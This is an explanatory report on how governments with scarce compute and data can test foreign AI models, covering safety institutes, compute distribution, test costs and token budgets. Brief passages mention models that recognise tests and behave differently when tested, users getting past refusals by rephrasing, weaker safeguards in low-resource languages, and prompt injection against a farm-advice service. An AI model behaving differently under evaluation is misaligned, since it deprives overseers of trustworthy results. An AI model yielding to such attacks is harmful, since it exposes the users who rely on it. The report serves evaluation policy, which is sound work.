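# How countries with little computing power and data can test AI models

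## What national model testing is and what is scarce

In national model testing, a government, or a body working for one, examines AI models to learn what they can do, what harm they could help people cause and how well they serve the country's own users. It mostly concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which take in text, images or sound and produce text, computer code or actions on a computer. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the leading models. Other countries receive them as finished products, and their governments must decide whether to buy them for schools and clinics, whether to allow them on the market, and what to tell the public.

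Some governments have set up AI safety institutes to help with such decisions. The term covers any state-backed body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its current name. The United Kingdom and the United States created the first two in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and a larger group of governments agreed to link their institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

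In 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. The network also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by the UK, according to the UK government's December 2025 press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members have tested the same models together in three published exercises. Most members are rich countries, and most of the world's countries are not members. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that Kenya is the only African member.

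### From training to testing

Developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and each time it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with feedback on its answers. The model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training it. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

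When someone asks a trained model to plan a trip, it uses what it learned in training to write an itinerary, and its weights don't change. Engineers call this inference, and the operations it takes are inference compute. Testing a model is also inference, because the tester sends it questions or tasks and scores the responses without training it again. A country that could never build a leading model may therefore still be able to test one.

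Inference still costs money, and newer models use more of it. Many write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which improves results on hard problems but takes more computing on every question. Testers pay for that reasoning just as ordinary customers do.

### The vocabulary of a test

Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. For example, "test" might be one token and "retesting" two or three. They charge for both the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. Many models split text in less common languages into more tokens than the same text in English. A low-resource language has little digital text and few test sets, however many people speak it. Adan and colleagues cite research by Solatorio and others showing that speakers of these languages pay more for the same useful output, at prices set in US dollars. The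 same test can therefore cost more in a low-resource language than in English.

A run is one complete attempt by a model at one task. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the run lasts from the first instruction to the final code. Models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a careful tester does several runs of each task.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA, for example, has graduate-level science questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share it gets right. An agent task gives the model tools and a goal and lets it act over many steps. The tester might give it a web browser and a mailbox, tell it to order printer paper from the cheapest supplier, and then check whether it placed the right order. Each step uses tokens, so one agent task can cost as much as many exam questions.

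Some answers can't be marked against an answer key. If a tester asks a model for a letter to defraud pensioners, and the model refuses but then writes half the letter, someone has to decide whether that counts as help. An automated judge, which is a second language model, can grade such answers cheaply and quickly, but it can be wrong, and it may be wrong more often where its grades are hardest to check. In the network's 2025 exercise on agents, automated judging was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan and colleagues.

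Testers also differ in how much of the model they can reach. Black-box access means only sending inputs and reading outputs, as a ministry official does with an ordinary paid account. White-box access means inspecting or altering the model's internal workings. A university can get it by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its researchers could then retrain the model to stop refusing requests and see what it is able to do. Such retraining is the main exception to the rule that testing needs only inference, though it takes far less computing power than pre-training. Casper and others have argued that black-box access is too little for many rigorous audits. Adan and colleagues accept this but add that whether black-box access is enough depends on what the tester wants to know, which matters for poorer countries. A ministry choosing a chatbot for tax questions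 can learn most of what it needs through black-box access.

### Four things a test can measure

Capability is what a model can do, such as solving mathematics problems or summarizing a court ruling. Testers have to choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. Measuring its best performance requires elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do by giving it better instructions, more tools or more attempts.

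Dangerous capabilities are those that could help someone who means harm. The same testing methods apply, but the tasks come from fields like biology and computer intrusion, and a tester who fails to draw out a model's full abilities may call a dangerous model harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

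A model may know how to do something harmful but refuse to say. Testers measure the strength of this safeguard separately, by how much effort it takes to get past the refusal. Users can sometimes do so by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Safeguards may also vary with language. Adan and colleagues cite research in which models produced more harmful content in low-resource languages, and note that standard safety tests rarely check for this difference.

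A model is fit for local use if it gives correct, safe and intelligible help to the people who will rely on it, such as a nurse asking about a dosage in Kiswahili or a farmer asking about a local pest. A test can be rigorous and large without measuring this well. AfroBench, a benchmark from the African research community Masakhane, covers 64 African languages, the widest coverage so far, but many of its tasks are adapted from English datasets. A low score may mean that the model is weak in the language or that the questions are poorly translated.

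A country can rely on some of these results more safely than others. If AISI finds that a model gives real help with a dangerous pathogen, that finding also applies in Kenya, because the biology is the same. But a Kenyan hospital can learn very little from a British finding that the model answers patients' questions well.

### When an evaluation is meaningful

An evaluation is meaningful to a government if it is relevant to a decision the country can make, its results arrive in time for that decision, and their error is known.

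A country with no leading AI developer can still make some decisions about AI models, though fewer than people debating AI regulation often assume. It can decline to buy a model, withhold permission for some uses (such as medical advice), or warn its citizens. It can also prepare its defenses, for instance by telling banks to fix their software before criminals get a model that finds flaws quickly. Withholding permission has the least effect on open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release, but a failed test may still justify a warning about them.

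Each of these has a different deadline. A test that informs a purchase must be finished before the contract is signed, which is easy when the model is already on the market. Defense is harder, since attackers get the model on the day of release. To prepare before then, a government needs to run a pre-deployment evaluation, a test of the model before its developer releases it, or at least see the results of someone else's. Adan and colleagues found no African benchmarking project in their sample with documented access to a model before release, and conclude that the evidence arrives after release decisions. That is a serious limit, but the developer makes those decisions, and a benchmark published a month after release can still help a ministry decide what to buy.

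A test score can be off by chance, because a different set of questions or a second run would have given a slightly different result. It can also be off because the method of measurement is biased, and adding questions does not reduce bias. Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot for rural clinics. It writes 500 questions in Kiswahili, tests the candidate before the tender closes and has an automated judge mark the answers. The model scores 85%. The ministry can easily work out that the error from chance is about three percentage points either way, but nobody has compared the judge's verdicts with those of nurses who speak Kiswahili. If the judge passes all the right answers and a third of the wrong ones, a model whose true score is 77.5% will show 85%, because a third of the remaining 22.5 points is added to its score. The test meets two of the conditions, since it bears on a purchase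 and comes in time, but it fails the third because the ministry doesn't know how biased the judge is. The ministry could fix this cheaply by asking nurses to mark a sample of the same answers and counting how often the judge disagrees with them.

Members of the International Network have reached a similar view. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists their points of agreement. Among other things, they agree that evaluators should specify what they are testing for before they begin, include estimates of uncertainty, and consider performance across languages and cultures. Timing is not on the list, perhaps because several members can already test models before release.

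No tester, rich or poor, fully meets the third condition. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they perform in real use. Some models were trained on the test questions. Others can distinguish a test from real use, and so may behave differently when tested.

### Where the computing is

A test depends on computing power, access to the model, test data, software for running and scoring the tasks, and the money and agreements that keep them available. Of these, researchers have measured computing power best.

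*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) sorts countries into three groups by the types of AI chip that six large American and Chinese cloud companies offer there. It uses an October 2023 survey of the companies' websites that covered every cloud region, meaning a cluster of linked data centers in one area. The "Compute North" is the United States, China and 15 other places with chips suited to training models. The "Compute South" is 13 countries, almost all in the Global South, with older chips better suited to running models than training them. All other countries are in the "Compute Desert", where these companies have no AI chips for rent. The desert includes some rich countries and, by the paper's reading of the International Monetary Fund's income classes, all of the poorer ones.

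The Oxford team repeated the count in 2025 and added three European companies. The trade publication ITPro reports the results in *So much for data sovereignty*.

| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies covered | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| of which in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| of which in China | 27 | 22 |
| of which in the European Union | 11 | 27 |
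| Countries or territories with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |
| with chips suited only to running models | 13 | 9 |

The spread to new countries was slight. Some of the European growth must come from counting European companies for the first time. The recount includes only South Africa in Africa and only Brazil in South America. Argentina, Chile and Peru, which each had one region with older chips in 2023, are no longer on the list.

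Both counts record which chips a region offers but not how many, a limit that the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges. The distribution looks more uneven when chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, from customs and production records, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving roughly 18% for all other countries. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* lists high entry costs, weak energy and digital infrastructure, and limited local demand among the reasons private investors stay away.

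The figure that officials quote most about individual researchers is that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs. The United Nations Development Programme's *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution* includes it, along with an estimate that Africa has less than 2% of the world's data center capacity. The 5% figure comes from a guest post on the agency's site, *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs* (Tsado and Lee, 2024). The post draws on usage data for 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African platform that Lee co-founded. One percent had AI chips on site. Another 4% could pay for chips in the cloud, most of them up to about $1,000 a month, enough for about two hours a day on a chip from 2020. The other 95% worked on ordinary laptops or a free Google service with usage limits.

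The figure covers one platform's members and concerns access to chips, which matters most to people who train models. Testing takes less computing power. A tester who sends questions to a model on its developer's servers needs no AI chips, only an internet connection and a way to pay for tokens. The tester does need chips to host an open-weight model, perhaps to alter it or to keep patients' records inside the country, but cheaper ones may be enough. The OECD's classification of chips lists several that can run a large model but cannot train one.

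Hardware is not always the obstacle. Adan and colleagues describe a study led from Barcelona that tested AI on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria. The evaluation ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. African clinicians and researchers collected the images, but no African institution designed the evaluation or carried out the analysis. Adan and colleagues judge that the African sites were short of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the work.

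## Four answers to whether such countries should test models themselves

A government that wants evidence about foreign AI models has four broad options. It can build its own testing body, share the work with other countries, test only what nobody else will test for it, or rely on other people's tests. Few writers on the subject recommend just one. The researchers who propose an African institute, for instance, also want a continental forum and benchmarks in African languages. But a poor country has to decide what to pay for first.

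### Build a testing body

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an African AI Safety Institute that would serve the whole continent. A body "of one's own" here therefore means one for Africa rather than for a single country such as Kenya or Ghana.

Their case starts with harm that has already happened. They report that altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections. They also cite OpenAI's report that it banned a self-described youth organization that had used ChatGPT to write comments around Ghana's presidential election.

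They also argue that few African governments are watching for such harm. The Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries, found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy and reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it covered. Only Kenya had evidence of all three things the index counts: government frameworks, government actions and work by groups outside government. The data end in November 2023, so the count is probably too low now.

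Their remaining premise is that Africans should not leave the job to others. They write that technology companies have cut back their internal safety work to release products faster, and that foreign powers have long made decisions for Africa.

The institute would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region, work out policies and represent African priorities in international talks. It would also try to secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, the most capable ones. Testing foreign models is therefore the least certain of its jobs, although those are the models most African governments have to decide about.

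Researchers at the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi assumed that more AI safety institutes (AISIs) are coming and asked how they should differ from the existing ones. For *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, which the center launched in November 2025 at the event *Operationalising AI Safety* (2025), they compared existing and planned institutes in ten countries and the European Union. They mainly concluded that poorer countries can't simply copy the British or American model, because these countries have less money and technical capacity, and some of their most pressing risks, such as bias and low digital literacy, are local. The researchers also see a danger in following the several governments that have shifted their attention from safety to innovation. They recommend giving groups outside government a part in running the new institutes and choosing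 carefully where to spend.

Encode Justice (2025), a youth campaign group, argues that rich countries have a selfish reason to help. If global rules leave out the Global South, companies can exploit the gaps. Richer countries could also learn from places that already manage AI in informal economies and in many languages.

The newest attempt is in Eswatini, a southern African kingdom of little more than a million people. On October 27, 2026, its standards authority and AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organization, launched a center to help Africans assess, govern and certify AI systems, as allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports. The center also aims to reduce dependence on outside assessments, according to Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. Its laboratory for testing systems against local conditions is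 still only proposed. The approach is worth watching because Eswatini is adding AI to the work of an existing body, which should cost less than founding a new institute.

A year earlier, the Global Center on AI Governance, where several of Segun's co-authors work, opened a research hub with the University of Cape Town, using Canadian and British money. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes research and policy work there, but no program for testing frontier models.

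Segun and colleagues concede the best objection to their own proposal, which is that a shortage of computing makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models. They call such evaluations a core part of many institutes' work. They say the institute should work to get the computing, but they don't say what it would cost or who would supply it. Staff may be even scarcer than computing. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa for *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief from the nonprofit Partnership on AI. The brief describes a persistent brain drain to richer countries and finds that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to take on AI. The finding about certification bodies is directly relevant to Eswatini's plan.

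Supporters can reply that most of the institute's work needs little computing. Studying election disinformation or checking a locally built chatbot takes people, and a continental institute could spread its costs over the African Union's 55 member states. I think this answers the objection only for the local work.

An institute that cannot examine frontier models would still be useful, but it could not warn a government about a foreign model before its release.

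### Share the work

A group of countries can pay once to write the test tasks, build the software and train the staff, instead of each country paying separately. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) apply this reasoning to the Africa AI Council, a body set up by Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries. They want the council to form a working group of existing African experts immediately, then create a permanent regional task force. The task force would check that models in use meet safety standards and help member states build their own units. As those units matured, it would become a forum for exchanging methods.

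Speed is a large part of their argument. Plans for national AI governance often span 12 or 24 months or longer, and models change faster than that. A regional group could start sooner and cost less, and it would cover countries that have no plans.

*AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, also suggested that countries could divide the testing by region or theme, so that each became expert in its own part. The idea takes up one sentence of the post, and the OECD does not endorse it. For example, if countries divided the testing by theme, one institute might test all new models for help with biological weapons and another for help with computer intrusion. If they divided it by region, Kenya might test the models in Kiswahili and Singapore in Malay.

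Dividing the tests by theme would probably leave the most sensitive ones with the countries that do them now, because work on biological weapons, for example, requires rare specialists and security clearances. Dividing them by region would give poorer countries work that they can do better than anyone else, because they have speakers of the local languages.

Rich countries already share some testing work and computing. The same post describes an agreement between Britain and the United States to test public models together and exchange staff, and one between Britain and Canada to share computing. Dias suggests that developing countries could also pool computing and test data, and points to Southeast Asia, where governments have agreed on a common template for assessing AI risks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*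 proposes choosing partners by need rather than geopolitical bloc. Countries short of computing, for example, could form a partnership for access to cloud services.

Partners may also get better terms from developers. Segun and colleagues want a yearly African Union forum whose tasks would include negotiating with technology companies for the whole continent. A session at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 covered a similar idea. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* presents joint action as the way for developing economies to stop being "rule-takers."

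A Global South Network for Trustworthy AI also launched at the summit, meant to give these countries more weight in international talks on AI safety, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*. But the summit's commitments are non-binding, as Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) points out. A country therefore can't count on a partner to run a test.

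Secrecy is a harder problem. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, what a tester learns about a model may be commercially sensitive or affect national security, and institutes work under different laws. The EU's AI Office, for example, has a legal right to extensive access to models, while other institutes get only the access that developers agree to. An institute that tests a model before release may therefore be unable to share its findings with partners when they need them.

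Partners can avoid this problem by sharing only what isn't secret, such as software, methods and staff, and by testing models that are already public. That would help a ministry choose a chatbot, but it would be much less useful to a central bank that wants to fix its software before criminals can use a new model.

A region is also not always the right unit for testing. Dias cites estimates of 1,500 to 3,000 languages in Africa and about 1,200 in Southeast Asia. Eswatini would learn little about how a model handles siSwati from a regional test in Kiswahili. Worries differ too. Southeast Asian governments face AI-assisted fraud on a large scale, while Pacific island nations care more about environmental damage and control over indigenous data. Defenders of sharing can answer that the region should supply the tools and let each country write its own questions, but each country would then still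 have a good deal of work to do.

### Test what nobody else will

Galdon Clavell and Magaard would start with that work at home. Their employer, Eticas, audits AI systems, and in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026) they draw on a decade of its audits and assessments in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They think governments have become too focused on models. People encounter AI as part of a system, such as a benefits program or a hospital alarm, and a model that passes every laboratory test can still do harm in that system.

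Their most detailed example is a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for risk so that local offices know which families to visit. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of ranking, which means that if you pick one child who later suffered the predicted event and one who didn't, the model ranks the first child higher about 94% of the time. Despite this high score, the system identifies only 73% of the children who suffer the event at the threshold it uses, and the event happens to only about 3 children in 1,000.

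Suppose the system scores 100,000 children, about 300 of whom will experience the event, and flags the 5% with the highest scores. Those 5,000 children include about 219 of the 300, so the system misses the other 81. Nearly 4,800 of the flagged children will never experience the event. A social worker who has heard only the figure of 0.94 could easily conclude that an unflagged child is safe.

The audit also found that the model predicted whether a child would enter a protection program that involves separation from the family, not whether the child would be harmed. The auditors tested five possible targets and found that this one was used because the model could predict it best. Children whom the authorities had never noticed were therefore likely to get low scores, however badly they were treated. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had left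 them out of its training and testing.

Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Confidentiality rules still prevent the auditors from naming the country, so outsiders can't check their account. The audit is also weak evidence about general-purpose models, because the system it examined is a statistical model built on government records.

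Some of Eticas's thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia come closer. One covered a service that uses a language model to advise farmers in Kenya and India. Its developers had worked hard to base the answers on reliable documents, but they had no organized defense against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make the model misbehave. It was also unclear who would be responsible if bad advice reached a farmer, since several organizations supplied the data, the model and the service. Testing the underlying model in London would not have found either problem.

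Galdon Clavell and Magaard also argue that the existing institutes will not fill the gap, because governments designed them to study frontier models and dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Rich countries have other bodies that can examine systems in use, but most poorer countries don't. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of such systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have listed 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

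They overstate the institutes' neglect somewhat. Dias describes a joint exercise in 2025 in which members of the International Network tested safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and a Singaporean pilot that paired 17 organizations using AI with 16 testing specialists. But neither exercise tracked what happened to people after an AI system scored or advised them, which is the work they most want done. Their figure for the institutes' average budget, $10 million, is hard to reconcile with Dias's figures for 2025, which range from $36.5 million for Canada's institute to $82 million for the American one.

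The case for local testing is also technical. Rodolfo Corona, an AI researcher at Berkeley, says in Lokmat Times' *India pivotal force in shaping responsible AI for Global South* that a benchmark becomes less reliable when testers move it from a rich country to a poorer one. For example, Dias notes that a widely used bias test covers race, religion, gender and six other characteristics, but not caste. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still discriminate in one of the ways that matter most in India.

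Such tests can also be small. Eticas used 2,874 records from one hospital to audit Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is getting worse. Among patients aged 18 to 39 whom the system predicted would die, 67.9% of the men died, but only 39.3% of the women. The auditors found this by comparing the predictions with the outcomes, which doesn't require access to the model's weights.

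They still needed someone to give them the records. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana and could not get access. Local testing may therefore depend on the goodwill of a ministry that would rather not know the results, even though it does not depend on a company in California.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the scarcity of audits on a lack of demand. They argue that auditors will appear once somebody requires audits and pays for them. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants and loans, and to write into the contract that the results will be public. Eticas has a financial interest in this proposal, since its commercial arm sells audits.

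Dias puts more weight on shortages of skills, computing and time, but one of the practitioners interviewed gives an account that supports the argument from demand. The practitioner said that the companies that pay for such checks in the Global South mostly have foreign clients and pay because of rules like the EU's AI Act, so some companies do find testers when a rule exists.

#### Benchmarks instead of national models

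A bolder argument for local testing is that a country can use it to change the models themselves. Many governments are spending heavily on chips and on national models that are unlikely to catch up with the leading American and Chinese ones. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the budget of India's AI mission at about $1.25 billion, while Dias puts the country's initial allocation for trust and safety at roughly $2 million. On this argument, governments should put funding for good benchmarks in their own languages, laws and medicine ahead of spending on chips and national models.

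The reasoning is that developers want high scores to show when they launch a model, and will work to improve whatever score customers and researchers respect. Students did most of the work on MMLU, a 2020 benchmark with 15,908 multiple-choice questions. It was cheap to make, and developers quoted their scores on it for years. If Thailand's universities and medical board produced a hard, well-run medical test in Thai, developers might spend far more on improving their models' Thai than Thailand could.

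A government can put more pressure on developers by making purchases depend on benchmark scores. A health ministry could pay clinicians to write a few thousand questions, keep them secret, replace some each year, and let public hospitals buy only products that reach a minimum score. The benchmark would then inform the ministry's decision as well as the developer's.

The usual objection is that developers will learn to pass the test without improving the product, and this does happen. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Keeping questions secret and replacing them regularly reduces the problem, but the government then has to keep paying for new ones.

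It's also hard to show that a benchmark caused an improvement. On an easy science test in Hausa, a language of West Africa, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 6.1% of answers correct and its newer GPT-4o got 71.4%. But GPT-4o was also better at most other things, and might have made the same gain if nobody had written a test in Hausa.

Market size is the more serious difficulty for small countries. A developer may train a model specially to get into Indian hospitals, but it would lose little by ignoring Eswatini's. Dias adds that the EU's rules for AI companies have brought threats of tariffs, which most developing countries could not withstand. A small country would do better to require that the models it buys pass its benchmark than to ban every model that fails, and better still to do so with its neighbors.

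### Rely on tests done elsewhere

None of the writers discussed here fully supports the last answer, that poor countries should leave serious testing to others. But each of its premises has a supporter, usually someone who argues for a different answer.

The main premise is that most countries lack the means to seriously test a frontier model before release. Segun and colleagues concede that this is true of computing power. *AI Safety Institutes* makes the same point about money and expertise, and notes that public institutes must compete with very rich companies for engineers. Even the British institute opened an office in San Francisco to be nearer to them.

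Money spent on testing also can't be spent on other needs. Dias writes that in the poorest countries, ending hunger or ethnic violence "naturally" comes before checking AI. Wiaterek and colleagues regret that AI safety remains a background issue for many African governments, though a finance minister might not see this as a problem.

A country could also pay for a laboratory and staff and still have no unreleased model to test. Before release, a developer decides who may test its model unless a law gives someone else that right, and a small country has little to offer in return for access. Adan and colleagues found no African benchmarking project with documented pre-release access.

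The last premise is that other people's results will be good enough. This is plausible for dangerous capabilities, since findings about them hold in every country. When Britain announced its institute, it promised to make the findings available worldwide. Segun and colleagues accept that the risks of frontier models are universal, though they expect the harm to fall unevenly. Many small countries already take a similar approach to medicines, relying on larger regulators' approvals instead of repeating every trial.

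Together, these premises make a reasonable case for a government to read the published tests, ask sellers for their own results, and spend what it saves on protecting its hospitals and banks. As a supplement, Dias suggests that where testing a model is too difficult, a country can check the seller instead, by asking whether it keeps proper records, trains its staff and has a plan for accidents.

The best objection comes from Wiaterek and colleagues, who argue that countries absent from international discussions will miss important information about risks because nobody will volunteer it. This is likely because pre-release findings are sensitive. A country that relies on others may not learn that a model is dangerous until the news is public, when attackers learn it too.

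A defender can answer that joining an international group costs much less than a laboratory. Wiaterek and colleagues themselves call international engagement low in cost and high in reward. But other members might not share their most sensitive findings with a country that has nothing to contribute. A country might be a more welcome partner if it had some results of its own, perhaps from testing models in a language that no other member can test.

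Relying on foreign tests doesn't work for local uses. No foreign institute has a reason to check whether a clinic's chatbot understands siSwati, and a published average over ten major languages won't show whether it does. A country also needs a few people who can read foreign tests critically and judge, for example, whether the testers brought out the model's full abilities. The sensible version of this answer is therefore to keep a small staff at home and rely on others mainly to test for dangerous capabilities.

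### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement depends on cost. If a government can run a useful test of a foreign model for a few thousand dollars, the main reason to rely on others disappears. If testing each new model costs millions, a national institute makes sense for only a few large countries, and the rest need partners. The African proposal gives no figure, and the computing problem it raises concerns complex automated evaluations, which are among the more expensive tests.

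Cheap methods would narrow the gap if their results were accurate. A tester can use fewer questions, have an automated judge mark the answers, or study an open-weight model instead of a closed one. Each method saves money but may add an error that the tester cannot see. Supporters of local testing need these methods to work more than anyone, because they are asking the poorest testers to do work that nobody else has checked.

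The case for local testing assumes that a country can produce good questions and records more easily than foreigners can, but its own data laws may hinder this. Dias reports that AICE Africa, Eswatini's partner, had to adopt costly encryption and decentralized methods to assess AI safety under Kenyan and other African data rules, although anonymizing the data might have protected people equally well for far less money. Pooling data across a region would mean satisfying several such laws at once.

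Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect skills to follow funding, while Dias sees shortages that funding alone will take years to fix. Their disagreement could be tested if development banks begin to require audits. If most of the contracts go to firms in Europe, the shortage of local skills was real, but if African and Latin American auditors win them within a few years, the main problem was a lack of customers.

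Access to a model before its release matters for defense but not for most purchases, so a country can reasonably choose different answers for different decisions. For example, it could build its own tests for schools and clinics but depend on a partner for warnings about cyberattacks.

Countries that share a test must still settle who chooses the models, languages and dangers to test, and who decides what to publish and when. If a poor country provides translators but has no part in those choices, the resulting report may be good but cover a model the country never planned to buy. Supporters of regional bodies hope that neighbors will treat one another more fairly than distant powers do, but one member can dominate a regional body too.

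## How much computing a test needs compared with training

The computing a test needs depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text it processes. Engineers estimate it with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

To process one token, a model multiplies a signal by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights, so each token takes about two operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count. The estimate is rough because it ignores the work of relating each token to the text before it, which can be considerable when the text is very long.

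Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so we assume 100 billion active parameters. If a ministry gives such a model a quiz of 1,000 questions, at 2,000 tokens per question and answer, the quiz takes 2 million tokens. Processing them requires about 4 × 10^17 operations (a 4 followed by 17 zeros).

Agent tasks take far more computing. A suite of 100 tasks, with five runs of each and 30 million tokens a run, uses 15 billion tokens and takes at most about 3 × 10^21 operations. The true figure is probably much lower, partly because many runs end early. An agent's software also sends the growing record of its work back to the model at every step. The token count includes the whole record each time, but the developer's servers can store their earlier calculations instead of repeating them, which is called caching.

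If training a leading model takes about 10^26 operations, the quiz needs one 250-millionth of that and the agent suite at most one 33,000th. An AI chip doing 10^14 useful operations a second, a modest rate for a recent chip, would need about an hour for the quiz, up to a year for the agent suite and about 32,000 years for the training run. Twenty-four such chips could finish the agent suite in about two weeks.

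### Money and rate limits

Someone who tests a closed model pays for tokens and doesn't need even those 24 chips. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026), a test of AI agents that do office work for construction companies, calculates that about 10.2 million tokens would cost $57 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and $12 with its smaller Haiku 4.5 at June 2026 list prices. The actual cost of using DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, through a hosting service was $2.98.

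Opus works out at about $5.60 per million tokens, so the suite of 15 billion tokens would cost up to $84,000. The suite would cost about $18,000 with Haiku and $4,400 with DeepSeek. The quiz would cost less than $100 with any of the three.

Caching can cut these bills. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a cached token at around a tenth of the normal one. If nine-tenths of the suite's tokens came from the cache, the bill for Opus would fall by roughly three-quarters, to about $20,000. So a large agent test of one leading model costs tens of thousands of dollars, which is too much for many ministries to spend on every new release but far less than the cost of building a model.

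A tester with enough money may still run out of time. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testers often share a single connection to an unreleased model, with a limit on how much they can send through it, and some now get days instead of weeks for testing. If the limit were 500,000 tokens a minute, the agent suite would take almost three weeks even with nobody else using the connection. A tester with five days could complete less than a quarter of it, and having more chips of their own wouldn't help.

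### How the budget changes the score

The 30 million tokens in this example are a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task. Testers set such limits to control costs, but a low limit can make a model look weaker than it is.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by AISI researchers, measures how the computing a model uses during a test affects its results. The study ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The study also uses AISI's earlier results from two hacking tests, one with ten models and one with five. In total it covers 12 models, all from these two companies.

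Each model received far more tokens than usual. When the record of its work grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers in one run. On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task five times without being told whether its answers were right, and five more times with the result of each submission.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget, in points | Were scores still rising at the largest budget? |
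|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Yes, for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | For some models |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly for newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Most levelled off, but only after the usual budget |
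| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | No, all six levelled off within the usual budget |
| Hacking puzzles | 71 | – | 50 million | – | Yes, for all ten models |
| The Last Ones (a simulated attack on a company network) | 1, with 32 steps | – | 100 million | – | For three of five models |

Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The small gain on TerminalBench therefore comes from adding only about a third more tokens to an already large budget.

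A score could also count as "still rising" after only a small gain. McFadyen and colleagues compared each score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and counted it as still rising if the model was gaining at least one point for every tenfold increase in tokens. A model that gained 0.4 points from the last doubling would pass. The hacking results are still important, because a tester who stopped at 50 million tokens a puzzle would not have found the limit of any of the ten models.

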